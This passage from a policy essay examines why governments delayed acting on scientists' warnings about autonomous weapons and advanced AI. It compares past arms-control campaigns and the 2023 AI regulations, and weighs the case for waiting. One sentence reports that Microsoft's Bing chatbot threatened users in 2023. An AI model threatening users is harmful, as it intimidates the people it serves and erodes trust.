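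Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to make human dignity their main argument. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, however accurate the machine becomes. The Open Roboethics survey suggests that this argument would have appealed to the public, since it was close to the reason respondents chose most often. It might have been less effective with governments, which is why Russell had appealed to their self-interest in Geneva.

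### "Terminator" and "Slaughterbots"

Many people have blamed films for making the subject look like fiction, and have blamed campaigners for encouraging this with the phrase "killer robots". Carpenter tested part of the claim in the 2013 poll. Some respondents read about "lethal robots" and the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", while others read about "robotic weapons" and "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". The wording made no difference to support for the campaign. Carpenter concluded that people were afraid of the weapons themselves, not reacting to the label.

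This is good evidence that the campaign's slogan did not create the public's fear. It doesn't show that the imagery was harmless, because Carpenter tested only words, and asked whether people opposed the weapons but not whether they expected to see them soon. Someone can strongly oppose a robot from a film and still think it is a problem for their grandchildren. The name seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign, and it probably helped a small organisation get into the news.

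Science-fiction imagery may have done more harm among officials, since the British MPs and the White House brought up science fiction when they considered long-run risk. It also misrepresents the small, cheap weapons that the signatories of the July letter feared.

In November 2017, Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons. In it, an executive shows off a palm-sized drone that can recognise a face and fire a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats in Geneva during the first meeting of the UN's formal expert group on autonomous weapons. It made the argument about cheap mass killing much easier to grasp than Russell's slides had. The campaign had no real victims to point to, but the film used actors to show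 what such attacks could do to people.

An effect on opinion or policy is harder to find. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) reports that 56% of people in an international Ipsos poll opposed autonomous weapons in January 2017, ten months before the film, and 61% did in December 2018. The rise is small, and the Google protest and the boycott of KAIST also came between the two polls. The Russian ambassador complained in the month of the film's release that the talks were about science fiction, so the film evidently didn't convince everyone there. A year later, Russia blocked negotiations and got the 2019 talks shortened.

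### Concern in 2026

Opposition to the weapons has been fairly steady since then. In December 2018, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed their use and 22% supported it, according to Ipsos's *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019). A survey of 28 countries that Human Rights Watch published in February 2021 again found more than three in five opposed. At the time, the talks had stalled because the CCW's members couldn't agree on a programme of work.

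Concern about AI in general has become much more common. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). Monmouth worded its 2015 question differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap of nearly 30 points is too large for wording alone to explain. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

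Little evidence suggests that this concern has changed policy on weapons. More governments want binding rules than in 2015, and 28 countries had called for a ban by January 2019. But public opposition to the weapons hardly changed between 2018 and 2021, so it is unlikely to have changed these governments' minds, unless voters had started to care more about the issue. The polls don't show whether they had.

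The United States is the clearest case because Americans are now so worried about AI, yet in 2026 its delegates helped remove from the draft text a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI. Respondents to the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls answered questions about AI in general, and many may have been thinking of their jobs or their children. A politician who wants their votes can offer rules on chatbots or data centres without restricting the Pentagon.

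## What was different when governments did act on scientists' warnings?

Governments have sometimes taken scientists' advice on dangerous technology, even when few voters were paying attention. Five cases are useful comparisons with 2015: the atomic scientists' campaign for international control, the agreements on biological weapons, missile defences and blinding lasers, and the AI warnings of 2023. Scientists got most of what they wanted when the leading military powers could do without the weapon, but atomic bombs were too valuable to give up. In 2023 governments moved faster than in most of the other cases, but they didn't impose the pause that thousands of signatories had requested.

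### Atomic weapons

The atomic scientists had several advantages over the AI researchers of 2015. They had built the weapon themselves, everyone knew after August 1945 what it could do, and politicians and reporters wanted to hear from them. In 1944, while the bomb was still secret, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt about an arms race. The Franck Report, which scientists on the American project sent to the secretary of war in June 1945, predicted that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

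The scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but at first they couldn't say how it would work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that Bohr gave no specifics. In March 1946, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants produced a detailed plan for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would fail, so they proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that none would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

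President Harry Truman's administration chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and he made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Under his version, no country could veto punishment for violations, and Soviet officials would have to reveal their resources before the Americans gave up anything important. The Soviet delegation proposed instead that all countries destroy their bombs within three months and that the veto remain. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

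Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the failure. The two powers distrusted each other, their interests conflicted around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The scientists were also outside Truman's inner circle and had no effective response to Baruch's appointment. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after one meeting. Public attention didn't clearly help them either, since most Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, though they doubted it would last long.

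The same scientists had more success with domestic policy. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that put a civilian commission in charge. That law needed the agreement of Congress and the president, while international control also needed Stalin's.

### Biological weapons

The closest parallel to the July letter is a petition that 22 American scientists started in September 1966. They warned President Lyndon Johnson that chemical and biological weapons could become far cheaper and easier to make than nuclear ones, which would make many more countries capable of mass killing. In Geneva, Russell used much the same argument about small autonomous weapons, and in Issues in Science and Technology he cites the petition as a precedent.

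The petition's organisers presented it on 14 February 1967. By then more than 5,000 scientists had signed it, including 17 Nobel Prize winners, according to the press release *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967). Four of the scientists spent an hour and a half with President Johnson's science adviser and a senior arms control official, The Harvard Crimson reported. They wanted a White House study of the whole policy on chemical and biological weapons, a promise that the United States would never use such weapons first, and an end to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam. They also wanted the country to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of gas and germs in war and which nearly every other nation had joined.

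Johnson made no such promise. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas test, and members of Congress began to ask questions. Richard Nixon became president the following January and ordered a review. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped to organise the petition, knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and sent him papers on the subject. On 25 November 1969, a little over three years after the petition began, Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely. Britain had already proposed a treaty against them, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

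The usual explanation is that the United States didn't need biological weapons. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while germs act slowly and could infect the attacker's own troops. Russell writes that Nixon became convinced that biological weapons would ultimately make the country less safe. The United States had little to gain by perfecting a weapon that even its poorest enemies could copy.

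Nixon went further than the scientists had asked on biological weapons but did less than they had asked on chemical weapons. He ruled out the first use of lethal gas but kept tear gas and herbicides. The scientists had made both requests in the same letter, and Nixon answered both in the same year. The clearest difference between the two cases is that American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

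The treaty was only a partial success. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after joining.

### Missile defences

Scientists wanted to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. According to the National Security Archive, they argued that such a system was so complex that it probably wouldn't work, and that building it would speed up the arms race. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles and its rival builds a defence that should stop 30% of them. The first country now needs about 1,430 missiles to hit as many targets as before, and it has to build them before it knows how well the defence works. Both countries end up spending more without becoming safer.

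Scientific advisers inside the American government had successfully opposed earlier missile defense systems. The public campaign grew after the government announced where it would put a new one, called Sentinel. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019) describes how, by the early summer of 1968, a researcher at the University of Washington had established that at least seven of the first ten locations were very close to cities. A congressman from Seattle put the findings into the official record. The dispute had shifted from nuclear strategy to the placement of nuclear warheads near people's homes.

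In 1969 Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities, but the project, which he renamed Safeguard, survived in the Senate only on a tied vote. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. The treaty came about four years after the public campaign began and more than a decade after the first objections inside the government.

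Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, contrast these scientists' success with the failure of 1946. In their account, the experts who opposed ABM systems agreed on concrete goals and built links with American policymakers and Soviet scientists, which let them change how both governments thought about nuclear deterrence. That probably mattered, but the treaty also needed only two signatures, and each side could check by satellite that the other obeyed it.

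The two powers weren't giving up much, either. In 1975, Congress voted to close the only American missile defence site almost as soon as it was fully working. Both armed forces wanted missiles with multiple warheads, so the agreements of 1972 didn't limit how many each missile could carry, even though multiple warheads also drove the arms race. In 2002, an American president who did want a wider missile defence withdrew from the treaty.

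### Blinding lasers

Walsh's model for a ban on autonomous weapons was the ban on lasers that permanently blind people. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross held meetings of eye doctors, laser scientists and military lawyers between 1989 and 1991. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale, and the American army was developing lasers that could blind. That October, the CCW's members adopted a protocol against blinding lasers.

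The ban took nine years, but campaigners faced several of the same obstacles as in 2015. They had few victims to point to, most voters had never heard of the weapon, and any member of the CCW could have blocked the ban. None of these obstacles alone can therefore explain why autonomous weapons still have no protocol.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, attribute the ban's success partly to how little armies had to give up. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which is nearly as useful in a fight. The protocol covers only lasers designed to blind permanently, so range-finders and other laser equipment remain legal even if they sometimes damage someone's eyes. Scharre and Lamberth add that an early ban works better when it is based on a weapon's purpose than when it relies on technical details, which may change. The July signatories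 couldn't easily have copied this, because they objected to how a weapon chooses its targets, and armies may want that feature for many purposes.

The conference that adopted the laser protocol was also supposed to deal with landmines. The members and the consensus rule were the same for both, and far more people knew and cared about landmines than about lasers. But many armies relied on mines, and the conference produced only weak rules on them the next year.

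### The AI warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. Within months, well over 100 million people had tried it. Ministers who had mostly depended on experts' descriptions of what AI could do could now try it themselves, for example by asking it to draft a speech. In March 2023 OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4, which passed many professional and university examinations.

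Eight days later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. The signatories called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories wouldn't stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Russell, Bengio and Musk. The January 2015 letter had not included a deadline, a threshold or a role for governments.

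The Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, took the opposite approach on 30 May. Its one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it proposed no policy. The signatories included Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Company heads could sign this statement and keep training models, which was much harder to do with a call for a pause.

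The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, responded in less than two weeks. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously." *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that he also backed the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. The comparison with nuclear weapons was popular but is not encouraging for supporters of such an agency. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers have mostly taken the failure of Baruch's plan as a warning, though a few have revived the idea of international control.

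Guterres made the experts sound more united than they were, as Fisher and Severini point out. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that some of those raising the alarm were company chiefs who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the AI industry, and the philosopher Émile Torres objected to the ideology behind the race to build general AI. Hinton attributed some of his worry to being "mildly depressed". Governments in 2023 therefore acted without the expert consensus that officials had seemed to be waiting for in 2016.

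### What governments did in 2023

American senators quickly held hearings. On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified in July. The same month, seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. But Congress passed no law on the subject.

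President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October, a little over seven months after the March letter. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had been trained with that many, so the requirement was meant for later models, and the White House had seen little need for that kind of policy in 2016. Officials in 2016 had also mentioned films as a reason to take the danger less seriously, but Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

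Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models, and the British government now had staff responsible for long-run risk.

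The laboratories went on training larger models instead of pausing, and no government tried to stop them. A pause would have hurt the companies and their countries far more than safety tests did, and American politicians worried that Chinese laboratories would use the time to catch up. The letter's organisers also had no tested way to check whether a laboratory, let alone a foreign one, had stopped.

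The European Union, by contrast, already had a bill. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, but it dealt with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and barely covered general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added detailed rules for these models. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law the following summer. Developers of the most capable models now have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

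### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the requirement to report large training runs. His administration kept the American testing institute but took the word "safety" out of its name that June. Britain also kept its institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The summits continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with less emphasis on danger. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called an "AI Action Summit", and the American and British governments declined to sign its declaration. None of the summits produced a binding rule. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI diplomacy has in some areas moved faster than arms control, but has been more general.

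The European law has lasted best. The EU amended it in 2026 through a regulation that *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) lists as the "AI Omnibus", but the Commission still gained its main powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

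American officials could act within months because an executive order doesn't need Congress's approval, but for the same reason the next president could cancel it with a signature. The EU can repeal a law only if its Parliament and a large majority of its governments agree. These rules probably explain more of the difference between the US and the EU than any greater concern about AI in Europe does.

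### Why 2023 and not 2015

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for this kind of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly separately. Officials notice a problem because of, say, a disaster or a sudden change in a statistic. Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone in power wants them. Politics changes with elections and the national mood. For a short time, officials may have a pressing problem, a workable proposal and the will to act all at once, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window closes when the officials lose interest, leave office or feel that they have done enough.

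In 2015 conditions hardly favored government action. Neither danger had produced an event that officials had to respond to. The July letter made a proposal, but it lacked an agreed definition, and the January letter offered only a research agenda. No important politician had made either subject a priority.

ChatGPT made AI an urgent problem for governments in 2023. Researchers had spent several years working on ways to test models and on the idea of regulating them by the amount of computing used in training, so officials had proposals ready to adopt. Politics also favoured action, because the companies said they wanted regulation, many American politicians regretted having left social media alone, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI. The 2023 letters were probably not the main cause. The EU had proposed its bill two years before the March letter, and ChatGPT would have alarmed governments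 anyway. But the letters, especially the May statement, gave politicians a respectable reason to talk about extinction.

Kingdon's theory is easy to apply after the fact, because anyone can say that a window must have been open when a government acted. It does make one testable prediction, that governments will choose a ready proposal over one that fits the problem better. The events of 2023 support this. European legislators added to an existing bill, and Biden's officials used an existing law. The proposed pause responded most directly to the danger as the signatories saw it, but it was the least worked out.

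The theory also fits Nixon's decision on biological weapons, since he was a new president who faced a scandal over dead sheep and had a finished policy review. It fits the laser ban poorly, because diplomats negotiated the ban quietly over many years without a crisis.

A treaty is harder to explain this way, because several governments must be ready to act at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government is ready in three years out of ten, independently of the others. Two governments will both be ready in 9% of years, and five will all be ready in about one year in 400. Real governments do influence each other, and an event such as ChatGPT's release can make many of them ready together, so the true odds are better. Still, the need for governments to be ready at the same time helps explain why national rules came within months in 2023 and a treaty did not.

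It is also hard to tell when an opportunity to shape policy is about to end. Stix and Maas warned in 2021 that the opportunity to shape AI policy was closing because ideas and interests would soon become harder to change, but the largest one so far came two years later. They were right that talk of competition and arms races could crowd out other concerns, as it did in Washington in 2025.

### The cases side by side

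The table compares the five cases with the campaign against autonomous weapons. The entries are judgements, and several of them are open to argument.

| Case | Expert agreement | Precise request | Military value | Visible event | Public salience | Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1944–46 | High | Only from March 1946 | Very high | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | High | Both superpowers had to agree | No control |
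| Biological weapons, 1966–72 | High | Fairly precise | Low for a nuclear power | Sheep deaths, Vietnam | Moderate | President alone, then a treaty | Renounced in 1969, treaty in 1972 |
| Missile defences, 1968–72 | High among critics, with some dissent | Yes | Doubtful | Sites near cities | High in some cities | Two governments | Treaty in 1972 |
| Blinding lasers, 1986–95 | High | Very precise | Low | None | Low | Consensus | Ban in 1995 |
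| Autonomous weapons, 2015 | Fairly high | Yes, but for weapons nobody had defined | Potentially high | None | Low | Consensus | More talks |
| Advanced AI, 2023 | Divided | Yes in March, none in May | High, and high economic value | ChatGPT | Rising | Each government alone | Testing and reporting rules, no pause |

The weapon's military value is the explanation that best fits the results. Scientists got most of what they wanted in the three cases where the weapon was of low or doubtful value to the leading powers, and in none of the others. Scharre and Lamberth looked at a much longer list of attempts at arms control and also concluded that military value matters most, though they don't think it alone decides the outcome. Gas is useful in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, yet most armies have given it up because they find it horrible and fear that an enemy would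 reply in kind.

A precise request seems to help, since all three successful campaigns had one, but it isn't enough. Oppenheimer's plan was the most detailed of all, and the request for a six-month pause was clear, but neither succeeded. Expert agreement is even less closely linked to success. Physicists largely agreed in 1946 and failed, while governments acted on experts' advice in 2023 even though the field was divided.

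Success doesn't depend on a visible event or public attention either, as the quiet campaign against lasers shows. These do seem to make governments act faster, but they don't make them give up what they value. The American government had an official plan for international control within ten months of Hiroshima, and Biden had an order within eight months of the March letter, while the laser ban took nine years.

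The decision rule matters mainly when a powerful government objects. The consensus rule didn't prevent the laser ban, because no major power cared enough to block it. Agreement is also easier when few governments are needed, as with missile defences, although even these agreements have become harder to reach. Shaw and colleagues note that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

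Six cases can't prove any of this. Three of the six campaigns succeeded, and there are 20 ways to pick three cases out of six, so a feature present in three cases but unrelated to success would match the results perfectly one time in 20. With six such features, the chance that at least one would match is about 26%. The cases are also famous, and a random sample of scientists' warnings would include many forgotten ones. Hindsight may also affect the entries, since a weapon that governments gave up is easy to describe as one they never needed.

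Zaidi and Dafoe face the same problem with their single case, and they recommend studying how people made their decisions instead of relying on the outcome. Comparisons within a case help because they rule out some explanations. Nixon's different decisions on germs and herbicides, and the CCW's different treatment of lasers and mines, can't be due to a different president or voting rule. Other things did vary. In 1995 armies already had millions of landmines and hardly any blinding lasers, so mines may have been harder to ban because they were already in use as well as because they were valuable. Autonomous weapons in 2015 were more like the lasers in how little they were used, but more like the mines in their military value.

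## Was it reasonable to wait in 2015?

Whether the delay was reasonable depends on what officials knew in 2015 and 2016, not on how it turned out. They had good reasons not to regulate general AI yet, but much weaker reasons for skipping cheap preparations and putting off formal work on autonomous weapons.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can steer a technology fairly easily while it is new, but that nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, too much depends on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

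In 2016, the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to have much influence. It hoped its own inquiry would be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant".

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He advised governments to prefer decisions that would be quick and cheap to correct if they proved wrong. According to Genus and Stirling, this meant keeping several options open, moving in small steps and avoiding projects with high fixed costs. Collingridge also thought competition between firms or countries made it harder to change course, because rivals concentrate on perfecting the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

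This advice favours a moratorium on autonomous weapons over a permanent ban. States can lift a moratorium if the weapons turn out to save civilians, as Arkin hoped. A badly written treaty would be harder to correct, especially under a consensus rule, although countries can usually withdraw. Mass production would be the hardest mistake to correct, because no government can recall weapons that have reached the black market.

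### When it pays to wait

Whether it was reasonable to wait depends on how likely a disaster was, how much damage it would do, how much of that damage early action would avert, and what early action would cost. As an illustration, suppose that early action costs 1, a disaster would cost 100, and early action would avert 30% of the damage. If the chance of disaster is *p*, early action saves 30*p* on average, which is more than it costs when *p* is above about 3.3%.

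This assumes the government must act now or never. Suppose instead that it can wait, find out for certain whether the danger is real, and pay for action only if it is. Late action also costs 1, but averts a share *s* of the damage, probably less than 30%. Waiting is worth *p* × (100*s* − 1), while acting early is worth 30*p* − 1. As long as late action is worth its cost, acting early is better only if *p* is greater than 1/(31 − 100*s*).

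| Share of the damage that late action would avert | Chance of disaster above which early action is better |
|---|---|
| 30% | None (waiting is at least as good) |
| 25% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 0% | 3.3% |

The chance to learn first therefore raises the threshold a lot if late action works nearly as well as early action. As late action becomes less effective, the threshold falls back towards 3.3%. In the last row late action is useless, so the government would not pay for it. Governments can also miss the signs of danger. If they had only a 50% chance of recognising a real danger in time, the threshold in the 25% row would drop from 16.7% to 5.6%.

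Economists have studied this trade-off for decades. McDonald and Siegel found that an investor who can delay may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, pointed out that money spent on an environmental policy can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but that some environmental damage is permanent, which favours acting now.

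In Pindyck's example, a policy to stop a pollutant costs $2 billion and should bring benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend adopting it at once. But if the government will know in ten years whether the pollution is very harmful or only slightly harmful, waiting is better by about $87 million. A fairly small change in how permanent the damage is can reverse this answer. When Pindyck halved the rate at which the pollution clears, so that the damage lasted longer, acting at once was better by $162 million.

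Whether it is reasonable to wait also depends on how quickly people learn about the risk. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) argues that waiting on climate policy can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate may reach a tipping point soon. In 2015 nobody knew which of these cases AI resembled.

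Experts surveyed at the time put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 5% to 8% if human-level machines arrived, and the overall chance was lower because such machines might not arrive for a long time. These estimates are close to the 3.3% threshold but well below 16.7%, so they don't settle whether waiting was reasonable. The other inputs were even less certain. Nobody in 2015 could have shown that any particular rule would avert 30% of the damage, while the damage from human extinction would be vastly more than 100 times the price of a research programme. Much of the disagreement about waiting is over whether governments would get a good second chance to act.

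### The case for waiting

Officials in 2016 had reason to distrust predictions about AI. The field had gone through "periods of optimism and progress, only to be followed by setbacks", as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee put it. Expert estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and a law that made sense for one of those dates could be useless for another.

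Early rules would also have targeted the wrong systems. Legislators in 2015 would have been writing rules for programs that labelled photographs and played video games. Even in 2021, the first draft of the European AI Act barely covered the general-purpose models that became the main concern two years later. Rules can also cover too much, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions early attempts to regulate activity on computer networks as examples.

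Restricting research would also have held back useful technology, because weapons can find people with the same software that cars use to avoid them. It might have slowed safety research too. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes between learning about a technology by waiting and learning by doing, which means building more of it and seeing what happens. Learning by doing risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous, but waiting delays the benefits and may not reveal much. The paper proposes a cap on how fast a technology can grow, which regulators would adjust as evidence comes in. In 2015, regulators would probably have had to guess at such a cap for AI or set it too loose to matter. Researchers have since learned much of what they know about the risks of large models by building them.

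The argument for learning from experience before regulating is a strong case against regulating general AI in 2015, but it is much weaker for weapons, because gaining that experience would mean using them on people.

### The case for acting early

The best argument against waiting is that some early steps required little time or money. A formal expert group on autonomous weapons would have taken a few weeks of meetings and would not have committed governments to a treaty. To address long-run risk, governments could have funded useful safety research for a few million dollars and monitored progress more closely.

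Monitoring is especially good value because it improves later decisions. In the case above, late action would avert 25% of the damage, but governments would recognise a real danger in time only half as often as it arose. If a monitoring programme cost 0.1 and ensured that they always recognised it, its expected benefit would be 12*p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster. The benefit would exceed the cost once *p* was above about 0.8%, so even someone who thought most of the fears exaggerated could support the programme.

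Delay also gives more people a reason to oppose rules. Angela Kane, the UN's former disarmament chief, told a debate at Davos in January 2016 that "it may be too late" to prevent autonomous weapons (Sailhan, 2016, *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum*). She added that only a limited number of advanced countries were developing the technology. That was a reason to act quickly, because few governments yet had much to lose from a ban. By November 2026, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute was warning that criminal groups and even individuals could easily buy or make such weapons, Mother Jones reported.

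Some of the feared harms, such as human extinction, would also be permanent, and others, such as the spread of cheap weapons, would be very hard to reverse. Governments that waited too long would therefore be less likely to get a second chance. This doesn't justify every precaution, since a ban on useful research can also do lasting harm.

### Should governments demand evidence first?

Many officials and researchers think governments should not restrict AI until they have good evidence of harm. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, gave a similar reason for vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. The same year, 17 researchers wrote that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further, arguing that estimates of the probability of disaster from general AI are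 meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding evidence before acting can prevent governments from ever getting it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. There is also no data on a new kind of disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

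Casper and colleagues separate rules on what developers may build from rules on how they work, such as duties to register large models, assess their risks and report accidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers build. But they think it is a reason to adopt rules on how developers work at once, because registration and reporting produce evidence. They list 15 such measures. By February 2025, Britain had adopted only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

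Registration and reporting do burden developers, who have to do the paperwork and may face stricter rules later because of what they disclose. Casper and colleagues answer that if stricter rules follow, it will be because the evidence persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This seems right, though the paperwork may be harder for small developers than for the largest companies.

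Their historical comparison is less convincing. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and note that industries used similar arguments to delay rules on acid rain and climate change. But scientists had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, and nobody had comparable evidence about general AI in 2015. Many of the AI sceptics were also academics with no product to protect, and asking for more evidence can still be reasonable when done honestly, even though tobacco companies abused the same argument.

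The criticism fits the weapons talks much better. In Geneva, Russia objected that there were no working models, yet Russia, China and India all called it premature to discuss sharing more information. A government that says too little is known while resisting sharing what it knows can put off acting indefinitely. The White House handled long-run risk better, since it at least recommended regular reports on progress towards general AI.

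*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives another reason why regulators may have to act on incomplete information. When AI is part of critical infrastructure, one failure can quickly spread to other systems. This was a small worry in 2015, when little critical infrastructure used AI.

### How the weapons forecasts turned out

The July open letter's signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades", and Russell's robotics colleagues said 18 months at most. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel laureates said 20 to 30 years. British delegates said the weapons might never exist.

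The Turkish Kargu drone appeared in 2017. The current version, the Kargu-2, is about the size of a dinner plate, flies at up to 90 miles an hour and carries three pounds of explosive, enough to destroy a vehicle. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the Kargus in Libya in 2020 had acted autonomously. But the words he quoted from the UN report, "hunted down and remotely engaged", don't show by themselves whether a person approved each attack, so the case is only suggestive.

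By 2026 there was much more evidence of autonomy in war. Mother Jones reported that many drones in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. An operator has presumably chosen the target by then, so these drones don't quite meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Letting the software choose would probably be a small technical step, though. In Sudan, drones caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026. Some of these drones were semi-autonomous, but the article doesn't give a separate figure for them.

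The forecast of "years, not decades" has held up well. The forecast of 20 to 30 years was too long for a machine that can find and attack people, although it may still be right for one that follows the laws of war as well as a good soldier. The British forecast is almost impossible to check because Britain's definition is so narrow. The scientists' worst fear, a shipping container full of small drones released on a city, has not happened yet.

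Officials could have doubted the later dates at the time. The robotics researchers' forecast relied on parts that already existed in 2015, and a defence ministry could have asked its own engineers how long it would take to combine them. Britain's defence ministry already thought some autonomy was probably achievable.

### How the forecasts about general AI turned out

In October 2016 the White House said general AI was "at least decades" away. That forecast hasn't been proved wrong, because AI in late 2026 still can't do everything that people can, and it can't be proved right before 2036. But it looks much less likely to be right than it did. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher had not expected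 AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

That comparison comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores predictions about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.

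Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on employment or output by now, and Todd agrees there haven't been any. The scoring covers a short period of unusually fast progress, some of the predictions Todd scored were Todd's own, and the results can't show that people in 2016 made the same mistake. Still, they show that experts and good forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction, so agreement among them is a poor reason to skip precautions.

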